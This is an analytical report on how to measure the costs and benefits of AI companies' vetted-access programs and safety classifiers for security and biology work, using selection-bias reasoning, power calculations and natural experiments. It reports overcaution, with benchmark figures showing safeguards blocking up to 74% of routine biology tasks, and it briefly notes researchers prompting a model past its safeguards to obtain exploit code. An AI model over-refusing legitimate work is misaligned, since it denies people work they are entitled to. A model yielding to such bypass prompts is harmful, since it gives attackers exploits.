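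That calculation is valid only if approval had no effect on teams that never used it. If each of those four teams produced one fewer report a month because it was preparing for the program, the six active teams must have gained 34 reports in total, or about 5.7 each. The calculation could also overstate the gain from access, since a firm that hired a certified tester in order to qualify would do better even if nobody switched the access on.

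Skipping these steps and comparing the six active teams with the four inactive ones would let self-selection distort the result again, because teams with a lot of exploit work have the most reason to switch access on quickly. The effect of approval is relevant when Anthropic considers admitting more teams, since some of them won't use their access either. The effect of use is closer to the cost of the safeguards.

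### The burdens of joining

Any comparison between members and standard users includes the burden that the program's obligations place on members. Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide registration details, and Red Team applicants must also collect certificates and test reports.

Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic already keeps most Fable users' data, but this requirement may be a serious obstacle for a firm that has promised its clients that no outside company will store their data. In September, van de Meer wrote that organizations with a zero-retention arrangement couldn't join. The program now accepts them for internal work if they have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, and this change alone may make its membership in December different from its membership in September.

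Login rules can take even more time. Red Team members need phishing-resistant login protection, such as physical security keys. In the Console, they also have to turn off API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to Anthropic's servers. A team whose automated tools use these keys has to rework those tools.

Firms that use Claude for client work face limits on how they deliver that work. In an approved managed service, the firm's own staff run the model and review the results, and clients never see the raw output. Firms that want to sell a tool where clients type their own requests can't yet apply. These limits therefore still prevent some work even after Anthropic lifts the safeguards.

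Suppose lighter safeguards save a team 20 hours a month, but following the program's rules takes six. A comparison with standard users would find a saving of 14 hours. That is the correct value of membership, but it understates the burden of the safeguards by six hours. If the application also took 15 hours, the team would be an hour behind after its first month, and anyone who ended the study there would conclude that access was useless. Comparing members with teams still in the queue avoids part of this problem because those teams have filled in the same forms.

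Some of the obligations are useful in themselves. Phishing-resistant logins make break-ins less likely, so a study that counted security incidents might attribute to the AI model a benefit that came from the logins.

Standard users have also gained some of the program's benefits without its obligations. In August, Anthropic opened Mythos 5 scans to Enterprise customers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In Claude Security, these customers can have the model scan their own code and suggest patches, but they can't give it other instructions. A company that only wants to find flaws in its own software may therefore lose little by staying out of the program, but the scans don't help a team that needs a working exploit.

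An upcoming rule change could help measure the burdens separately. From December 15, 2026, Defense members will also need phishing-resistant logins and will no longer be able to use API keys in the Console. Their safeguards don't change on that date, and Red Team members already meet both requirements. If Defense members' output fell by 4% in the following month while Red Team output rose by 1%, the estimated loss from the new rules would be about five percentage points. This estimate would probably be too low, because Anthropic has been urging Defense members to switch since October, and those who did will have felt much of the effect before the deadline.

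## Biology access programs: few users and slow results

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer lighter safeguards to vetted biologists. A biology lab that gets access today may not know for ten years whether the model helped it make a drug, while a security team can count the flaws it fixes in a month. The companies' program pages don't give the number of participants, and they name only a few organizations.

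### OpenAI's programs for biologists

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology, with stronger safeguards. It later introduced a program for exceptions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The models may give members more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but they still block anything associated with weapons or other acute risks. The program is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI. They request an application from their account representative, so a lab that isn't already a business customer has no representative to ask.

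In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model designed to reason better about fields such as biochemistry and genomics. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, and the lab supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. OpenAI reserves the model for organizations that work on human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance.

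A later program, Rosalind Biodefense, gives sponsored access to developers of defensive tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites qualified applicants from any country, including academic and nonprofit teams. One of the first participants is Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems that check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners, and it names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics.

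Like GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-Rosalind differs from the public models in capability as well as access. Neither the biodefense announcement nor Axios' article lists the requests that GPT-Rosalind still declines.

Trusted Access for Biology Research allows a fairer comparison because it covers the mainline models that everyone else uses. OpenAI's application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lists vaccine development, genomics, lab support and compliance work among the possible uses. Each organization may use its access only for the work described in its approved application. The form doesn't specify which safeguards OpenAI lifts, so a researcher would have to find out by sending the same requests from a vetted account and a standard one.

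### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in May 2025. It vetted them by hand, checking whether their organization was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how well it protected information.

Such exemptions mattered to many more people after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, because the model passed most biology questions to a weaker one. Anthropic narrowed the classifier behind this fallback in August, but deliberately did not extend the change to professional work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says the company checked that the new version would still generally trigger on dual-use research. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, virology, toxicology and molecular design were among the subjects that still triggered the fallback. Later that month,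 Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would be limited to its Opus models for the time being. It was setting up an access program with the US government and had enrolled the "first participants".

This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted researchers Mythos models with reduced biology safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes it as an invite-only beta in early September. By November, Anthropic was asking life scientists to apply. According to IntuitionLabs, Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers in the same categories as Fable, so a vetted biologist may still trigger them.

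The 30-day data storage could deter drug companies from applying if they won't allow data on unpatented molecules to be kept on another company's server, even if their researchers would benefit more than most. Anthropic exempts some security customers from the storage, but its product page lists no such exemption for life scientists.

Anthropic's other offers to scientists are easy to confuse with this program. It is giving away or discounting 10,000 Claude subscriptions for academic and nonprofit labs, and its AI for Science program grants up to $50,000 in credits per project. Neither lifts safeguards. Anthropic doesn't extend nonpublic models to AI for Science participants, so a discovery by one of them shows the value of using Claude free of charge. These scientists could still be a useful comparison group. They do research for a living and chose to apply, so they resemble the vetted biologists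 more than Fable's general users do. However, they would use a different model from the vetted biologists, and university labs differ from drug companies.

### Why established institutions get in

Individuals can join the lower tiers of both companies' security programs, but OpenAI's biology program takes only organizations, and the applicant must have authority to sign for the organization. On the application form, OpenAI asks the organization to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against abuse by its own staff, and a named person in charge of insider threats. The organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of its access, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this.

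These requests are reasonable because an institution is easier to hold responsible than a person, and labs that work with dangerous pathogens already operate under institutional rules. But a large drug company has a legal department and a security office that can fill in the form in an afternoon, while a professor with a personal subscription may never find anyone willing to sign it.

*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, suggests who is left out. The first poster reports that an overnight research job stopped without warning in August, and worries about scientists in Brazil and other countries where software and lab supplies are already scarce. A virologist in Taiwan has a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the virologist's question about whether the acidity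 inside cells changes while a virus replicates in them. An immunology doctoral student in the United States reports being limited in half of their work and proposes yearly background checks for individuals.

Such posts can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely start a thread to report that everything worked. Nobody has checked the requests either. Some of the writers may have more options than they think. OpenAI's form accepts organizations that have no OpenAI account yet, so the university in Taiwan could apply.

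Nationality probably affects admission as well. Rosalind Biodefense is open worldwide, but its government track is for the United States and its allies. After the suspension in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. Without membership lists, it is impossible to say how many foreign universities have been admitted.

All this makes selection bias likely, and in biology it may be especially hard to correct. A researcher can adjust for size or budget only if some organizations outside the program resemble those inside it, a condition statisticians call overlap. If nearly every member has an insider-threat officer and hardly any nonmember does, there is little overlap, and an estimate of what Amgen would have achieved without access would rest on the records of university labs that work on different problems with much smaller budgets. Large drug companies that haven't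 joined would be a better match, but they may belong to a competing program.

Results from members are also a poor guide to what excluded labs would gain. The post about Brazil argues that AI tools could make up for some of what poorer labs lack. If so, the labs without access would benefit most from it. But a lab that can't afford reagents can't test what a model designs. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommends that platforms hosting such tools keep access equitable and that developers record what they learn from restricting it. A record of which labs applied, and why some applications failed, would help determine how much excluded labs would gain.

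### How many labs a comparison needs

Even with well-matched labs, a small program can reveal only large effects. Suppose a researcher compares the average output of a group of vetted labs with that of an equally large group of standard ones. The smallest effect that the study has a good chance of detecting is about

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of labs in each group, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of output, a measure of how much labs differ for reasons other than access. The standard error of the difference, σ × √(2/n), is roughly the gap that chance typically produces between two such groups.

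The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would measure a gap too small to count as significant. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of studies would detect it, which statisticians call 80% power.

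For an invented example, say that labs finish an average of 10 projects a year with a σ of 5:

| Labs in each group | Smallest detectable effect | In projects a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.62σ | 8.1 |
| 20 | 0.89σ | 4.4 |
| 60 | 0.51σ | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.28σ | 1.4 |

With 20 labs in each group, access would have to raise output by 44% for researchers to be reasonably sure of detecting the effect. Most real improvements are smaller. A gain of two projects a year, or 20%, would be valuable to a lab, but detecting it reliably would take 98 labs in each group.

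Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true gain is two projects, a study with 20 labs in each group has a standard error of about 1.6 and gets a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The estimate must be at least 3.1 projects to be significant, so every study that detects the gain overstates it by half or more. Companies would presumably rather publicize those studies than the ones that detect no gain.

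Standard users are easy to add, but with 20 vetted labs, even an unlimited number of standard labs would only lower the smallest detectable effect from 0.89σ to 0.63σ, because the average of the 20 vetted labs remains uncertain. Counting people instead of labs doesn't solve this. Twenty labs with ten scientists each contain 200 people, but labmates share equipment, funding and a supervisor, so their results are correlated.

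Records of labs' output from before they had access help more. If labs' output last year has a correlation of 0.8 with their output this year, adjusting for last year's figure reduces the unexplained spread from σ to √(1 − 0.8²)σ, or 0.6σ. A study with 20 labs in each group could then detect an effect of 0.53σ. But the AI company would have to ask for these records when labs apply, and drug companies might refuse to share them.

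### Slow and secret outcomes

The most important output of drug research is an approved drug. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Axios, getting there takes 10 to 15 years from the discovery of a target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on), and only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. When GPT-Rosalind came out, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval.

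Waiting wouldn't solve the problem of small numbers. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% success rate, σ is 0.3. With 20 drugs in each group, access would have to raise the success rate from 10% to about 37% to be detectable. With 200 per group, the rate would still have to reach 18%. The results would arrive in the late 2030s, when nobody would be using the models under study.

Scientific papers appear sooner, but drug companies have good reasons to publish late. A competitor that learns of a promising molecule before the patent application could copy it, and one that learns of a failure can avoid spending money to repeat it. Outsiders therefore see some of a company's successes and few of its failures. If a member of an access program announces three candidate drugs, outsiders can't tell whether it tried five or fifty, or how many candidates it would have found without the program.

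Measures available sooner could stand in for drugs and papers. One is the hit rate, the share of designed molecules that attach to their target in a lab test. Others are the number of days from a question to a finished analysis, the number of rounds of lab work before a molecule is good enough to develop, and the share of experiments that work the first time. Labs can report all of these within months without revealing the molecule or the disease.

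A hit rate can provide evidence quickly. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in one test, Mythos 5.1 designed 12 molecules with a hit rate of 50%, while protein design projects usually achieve 10% to 15%. If the model's true rate were 15%, it would get six or more hits out of 12 only about once in 200 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The model may, however, have had easier targets than the usual project.

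Better results early in drug development don't always lead to more drugs. A lab that designs twice as many good molecules won't produce more drugs if it can afford to test only one of them in animals. Similarly, speeding up one part of development may shorten the whole process only slightly. HLTH (2026) reports that researchers using Mythos 5 accelerated "elements" of drug discovery about tenfold. If those elements take one year of a 12-year program, the speed-up shortens the program to 11.1 years.

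### Results from participants

Few results have come out so far, and none isolates the effect of lighter safeguards. The participants quoted in OpenAI's biodefense announcement mostly describe plans. Fourth Eon is "excited to test" GPT-Rosalind, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory intends to build it into a platform for engineering proteins.

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) covers research partnerships with six organizations, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb and the biotech companies Enveda and Generate Biomedicines. Udinmwen's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026) also reports that scientists used Claude to shrink components of a cancer therapy by 70% while increasing cell activity tenfold.

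These figures describe everything that Claude contributed, and Anthropic's own scientists also worked on the projects. Lighter safeguards probably contributed little to the 89%, because reviewing documents shouldn't often trigger a biology classifier, although it may occasionally, as one person on OpenAI's forum couldn't get a manuscript proofread. Normal safeguards might have made a real difference to the cancer therapy project, because molecular design is one of the subjects on which Fable hands over to a weaker model.

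Separating the effect of the safeguards from that of the model requires results from three setups: a public model with normal safeguards, the same model with lighter ones, and a stronger model with lighter ones. Comparing the first two setups shows the effect of the safeguards, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the stronger model.

Anthropic has published scores for the second step. In a 24-hour test of designing molecules that bind to a protein, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, a difference of 2.5 points. Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, lower than both. A biologist who designs such molecules and could use Opus 5.5 without safeguards would therefore miss little by not having Mythos.

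The first step is missing because Anthropic lists no score on this test for any model with its safeguards on. The safeguards could lower the score by anywhere from nothing to the full 82.6 points. The 0.7-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science doesn't narrow this range much, since that benchmark covers scientific computing in general, where biology classifiers may rarely trigger.

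### How often safeguards stop routine biology

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* fills part of this gap. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, worked with the group American Wetware on the BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks for AI agents, of which 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 are fictional projects that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard.

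LatchBio ran the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools. Safeguards stopped 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, depending on the combination. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. In almost every combination, safeguards stopped a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

The design of the test contributed to that last result. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs, so a filter that reacts to words was bound to do badly. Routine work can also be both legitimate and dual-use, as with a published study of a dangerous virus, and Anthropic deliberately blocks such work for standard users. The 74% therefore reflects both policy and error.

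Models that stopped more hazards also tended to stop more legitimate work, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. Stricter models were more cautious about everything and not noticeably better at telling hazards from legitimate work.

The most useful numbers for estimating an access program's value separate blocks by filters from refusals by the model. With GPT-5.5, a filter outside the model blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%. Only 60% of the tasks reached the model, so it refused about 7% of those it received. If it refused the blocked tasks at the same rate, removing the filter would cut the share of tasks blocked or refused from 44% to about 7%. The true figure would probably be higher, because the filter presumably caught the most suspicious-looking tasks. In OpenAI's August cybersecurity test, by contrast, removing the screening made little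 difference because GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly everything anyway.

In a second version of the test, models judged whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose from 4% to 20%, while the filter again blocked 40%. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok caught modestly more of the hazardous tasks, 14.5% to 19.6%, up from 13%. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary because the filter left few decisions to the models. If they hold up, making a model check more carefully for danger would also make it refuse a good deal of legitimate work.

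Like the security benchmarks, this one avoids selection bias, but it measures only blocked requests, and its rates are specific to its mix of tasks. The 40% figure for GPT-5.5's filter also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points because it is based on 61 routine tasks.

A comparison of users lacks this kind of information because it starts from the labs' output, so researchers have to guess how much the safeguards interfered with the labs' work. Running the routine tasks from a vetted account and a standard one would measure the difference in treatment directly. If the vetted account met 36 fewer blocks per 100 requests, and well-matched vetted labs finished nine more analyses per 100 requests of the same kind, each lost analysis would correspond to about four blocks. If both accounts met the same number of blocks, lighter safeguards couldn't explain a gap in output between the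 labs.

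## Sudden changes in access and safeguards during 2026

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier for all of the model's users. Nobody had to apply or wait, so the same biologists worked under stricter safeguards before the change and lighter ones after it. Comparing their work before and after such a change avoids the self-selection that distorts comparisons between vetted and standard users. Researchers have to follow the same people throughout and exclude anyone who started using the model because of the change.

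The method works only if output followed a steady trend before the change, so that a researcher can project how it would have continued, and nothing else that affects output changed at about the same time. A comparison group of people whom the change did not affect helps with both conditions, because holidays, busy seasons and new software influence their output too. As with the Red Team queue, difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change in output from the affected group's, assuming that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers cannot directly check this assumption, known as parallel trends, but it is more believable if the two groups' output rose and fell together for months beforehand.

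### The June suspension

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned worldwide the next day.

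According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker public models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws.

The suspension is useful to researchers because its cause had nothing to do with how much work users were getting done, and because it took effect without warning, so nobody could rush or postpone work in anticipation.

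Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that several Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, an older model that wasn't named in the government's order. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, confirmed that it was one of them. ENISA, the EU agency, was invited to join Glasswing but learned that access was no longer possible. Anthropic didn't explain how it decided who could continue, so comparing organizations like Dragos with those like ENISA would reintroduce selection bias.

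The suspension is evidence about the effect of losing a model, not about the effect of stricter safeguards. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests to Fable 5 already went to Opus 4.8, so the suspension changed nothing for them. It affected the requests that the classifiers had let through.

Suppose Fable completes 10 more tasks out of 100 than Opus 4.8 does, and the classifiers send 60% of a security worker's tasks to Opus but only 1% of an accountant's. During the suspension, the accountant completes 9.9 fewer tasks out of 100, and the security worker only 4 fewer. The security worker loses less because the safeguards had already withheld most of Fable's advantage. Using the drop in output to measure the effect of safeguards would therefore wrongly suggest that they affect the accountant more.

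The result for vetted users would be just as hard to interpret. Those who lost Mythos 5 but kept Mythos Preview lost an upgrade they had used for three days. Those left with only public models lost the stronger model and the lighter safeguards at the same time, so a drop in their output wouldn't show how much each loss contributed.

There was also no natural comparison group, because every Fable user lost access at the same time. People who had never used Fable could be used for comparison, but they had chosen not to use it, so self-selection would again be a problem. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans would have kept both models, and a researcher could have compared American and foreign programmers before and after June 12.

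The biggest weakness is the baseline, which covers only three days of use before the suspension. For a single team whose output varies independently from day to day, comparing those three days with the 12 weekdays of the suspension gives a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/12), or 0.65, times the daily standard deviation. With 20 working days beforehand, it would be 0.37 times. Studying many teams would reduce this error, but the three days would still be unusual because people were trying out a new model.

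Adding the weeks before June 9 doesn't solve the problem, because hardly anyone had Fable then, so comparing the suspension with May compares two periods without the model. Any drop would mostly reflect disruption, for example at a company that had just rebuilt its software around Fable and had to undo the work.

A researcher who instead measured what people gained when Fable came back in July would be measuring two changes at once, because the model returned with stricter safeguards. Its new cyber classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Fable added six completed tasks a week and the new classifier took away two, the researcher would see a gain of four.

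### The August change in biology safeguards

The August 7 revision is closer to a test of safeguards because the model stayed the same. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier blocks, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%.

In an invented example, biologists who use Fable 5 go from completing 40 tasks a week to 52, while physicists, whose questions rarely trigger the biology classifier, go from 60 to 65.

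| | Before August 7 | After August 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Physicists | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Estimated effect | | | 7 |

The physicists' gain of five tasks a week reflects everything that helped both groups, such as growing experience with the model. Without the revision, biologists would have gained the same five and reached 45 tasks a week. They reached 52, so the revision added seven.

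This assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of tasks. If their output would instead have grown by the same percentage, the effect is 8.7 tasks. The physicists' output rose by 8.3%, and the same growth would have taken the biologists to 43.3 tasks. Records from earlier months could show which assumption fits better, and a careful researcher would choose between them before seeing the result.

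Earlier records could also show that the groups' output was already diverging. Biologists might have been learning to word their questions to avoid triggering the classifier. If this had been adding three tasks to their output in each period of the same length, only four of the seven would be due to the revision.

Vetted biologists would have been a better comparison group than physicists. They do the same kind of work as other biologists, with the same grant deadlines and conference seasons, and a change to the standard classifier wouldn't affect them because they would already have lighter safeguards. But on August 7 Anthropic had promised such access without yet granting it, so there was no earlier output from vetted biologists on its newest models to record. OpenAI had admitted some biologists to its own program by then, but they used different models.

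Biologists may be the wrong group to study, because the revision mainly helps people who want to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or learn biology, as well as doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Professional research still triggers the fallback. For example, if everyday questions caused 90 of every 100 biology fallbacks and professional research caused the other 10, eliminating 85 of the 90 would reduce total fallbacks by 85% without helping researchers.

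A study of doctors or biology teachers would be more likely to find an effect. Research biologists whose work still triggers the classifier could serve as their comparison group, since they use the same model and see the same fallback notices. The study should select them by their work before August 7, because some might respond to the revision by asking Fable different questions.

### Other changes at about the same time

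The larger problem with August is how much else changed that summer:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with the stricter cyber classifier |
| July 20 | The Max and Team Premium plans include Fable 5, up to half of their usage limits |
| July 24 | Opus 5 comes out and replaces Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology |
| August 7 | The biology classifier becomes narrower |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 comes out with a looser cyber classifier and lower prices for some use |

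The July 20 change affected who could afford to use Fable. Subscribers could use it within their plans only through July 7, and then had to pay extra. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal to competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheaper access probably brought in people with more ordinary tasks, so the average user may have changed between early July and August. Tracking the same people over time avoids most of this problem, although they may also have used the model more once it cost them less.

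The new fallback model is harder to account for because it affected biologists much more than physicists. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life science tests, by 10.2 percentage points in organic chemistry. Biologists whose requests Fable passed to the fallback model therefore got better answers from July 24, two weeks before the classifier changed.

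Suppose Fable succeeds on 80% of a biologist's requests, Opus 4.8 on 60% and Opus 5 on 72%, and the old classifier flags every request. Out of 100 requests, the biologist gets 60 good answers in early July and 72 after July 24. From August 7, the classifier flags only 15 requests, so the biologist gets about 79 good answers (85 × 0.80 + 15 × 0.72). A study that compared August with early July would attribute all 19 additional good answers to the narrower classifier, although 12 of them came from the better fallback model. Data on physicists wouldn't reveal the error, since few of their requests go to the fallback.

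Starting the baseline on July 24 removes this problem but leaves only ten working days, and those days were unusual. Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 and came close to it on many tests, so some biologists probably switched to it altogether. On July 24, Anthropic also let programmers set up automatic fallback for requests that would otherwise have been blocked. A lab that turned this on in late July would get more done for a reason unrelated to the August revision.

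In September, Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards and released a new model on the same day. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the figure as roughly 60% fewer security-related interventions per session for some users. The two measures differ because interventions also include requests that Anthropic intends to block.

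Part of the reduction comes from a policy change, not from a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 lets standard users search source code for vulnerabilities, but still doesn't let them develop exploits. Anthropic also made it 75% cheaper to reuse text that the model has already processed, and estimated that typical work would cost about 25% less. If a security team fixed more flaws in September than in August, the reason could be the better model, the lower price, the new policy or the more accurate classifier.

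Axios also lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the September improvements. This is probably the August reduction again, because Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. Counting it twice would leave only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks, when the figure is closer to 15%.

Vetted users could help separate the effect of the new model from that of the change in Fable's classifiers in September. If security teams had moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 on September 1, they would have received the new model without the classifier change. Subtracting their gain from that of security teams on Fable would remove most of the new model's effect. But Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was to add Mythos 5.1 only "in the near future", so many vetted teams probably changed models later than the public did.

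Anthropic could isolate the classifier's effect by running both versions on the same requests. It did something similar before the September release, using past security conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Because the requests came from users of other models, they may include some that people had learned not to send to Fable. Like LatchBio's benchmark, the test measures only how many requests were blocked.

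Even a well-designed study of the September change might find little effect on the search for flaws, because standard users could already search source code with Opus 5, which had allowed this since July 24. In Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of trials, against 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. A team already using Opus 5 for these searches had almost nothing to gain when Fable 5.1 began to allow them. A small effect in September would therefore be weak evidence of how much the restriction had hindered the team in early July, when its alternative was Opus 4.8.

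### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how any of these changes affected users' output. The closest precedent is from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns for four weeks, starting around April 1. Users in neighboring countries kept access, so researchers had the comparison group that the June suspension lacked. They also had years of records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

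*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program that other people can install) on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, or by about half. The drop lasted two working days. Other measures of output showed no clear change, and neither did users who listed no organization.

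The two economists suspected that people spent those days looking for ways around the ban. Italian web searches for tools that hide a user's location jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Use of a network that disguises internet traffic also rose by about 9% over the week. Such workarounds make the measured loss smaller than it would be if everyone obeyed the ban, but the time people spend on them is also a loss.

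A year later, the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared four working days before the ban with four during it. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer bug reports and other issues in their projects. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban. One explanation is that ChatGPT made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) mentions experiments in which AI did not help junior developers and sometimes hindered them.

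Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, beginning eight weeks before the ban. During the ban, output in Italy fell 6.4% relative to the other two countries. It fell 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

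The length of the window can't fully explain why the two papers' results differ. The researchers suggest that four days was too short to capture the effect, but their own weekly estimates already show a drop of 7.9% in the first week, when the 2024 paper found no overall effect. The two papers also used different comparison countries and measured output differently. The earlier one mainly recorded whether a user had done anything productive on a given day, while the later one added up each user's contributions over a week. Someone who worked every day but got less done would show up only in the second measure.

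The 6.4% estimate also depends on the baseline. In the first two of the 16 weeks, Italian output was about 6% higher, relative to the comparison countries, than it was just before the ban. None of the weekly differences before the ban is statistically significant, so Bonabi and colleagues consider the trends parallel. But if the baseline is only the last four weeks before the ban, averaging their weekly estimates gives a drop of about 4%. Part of the measured loss may therefore be a decline that began before the ban.

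The papers also disagree about which alternatives were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe the rival chatbots Claude and Bard as still accessible during the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues say neither was available in these countries until later. Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't cover. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. The researchers treat these results as similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but a smaller drop where Copilot was fully supported is also what one would expect if some programmers had switched.

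Users had far better alternatives in June 2026. Opus 4.8 remained available in the same apps, other companies offered strong models, and few teams could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A study of the suspension would therefore probably find a smaller drop than Bonabi and colleagues did, even though Fable 5 was much more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023.

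## Access rules outside AI whose costs have been measured

Researchers have estimated how much restricted access burdens legitimate users in two older cases. The United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens after 2001, and the chemical company DuPont loosened its restrictions on patented research mice in the late 1990s.

### The rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law prohibited the purchase, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm. It made the rules much stricter after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people.

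*Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) describes the later rules, which work much like an access tier. Laboratories must register any select agents they possess, and everyone who handles one must have a legitimate need and pass a background check. The law bars some people outright, including those with serious criminal convictions and users of illegal drugs. By the end of 2012, the government had registered more than 400 facilities and approved over 13,000 people.

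Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined published research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus for signs that the laws had harmed it. They compared it with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes lung infections and isn't on the select agent list.

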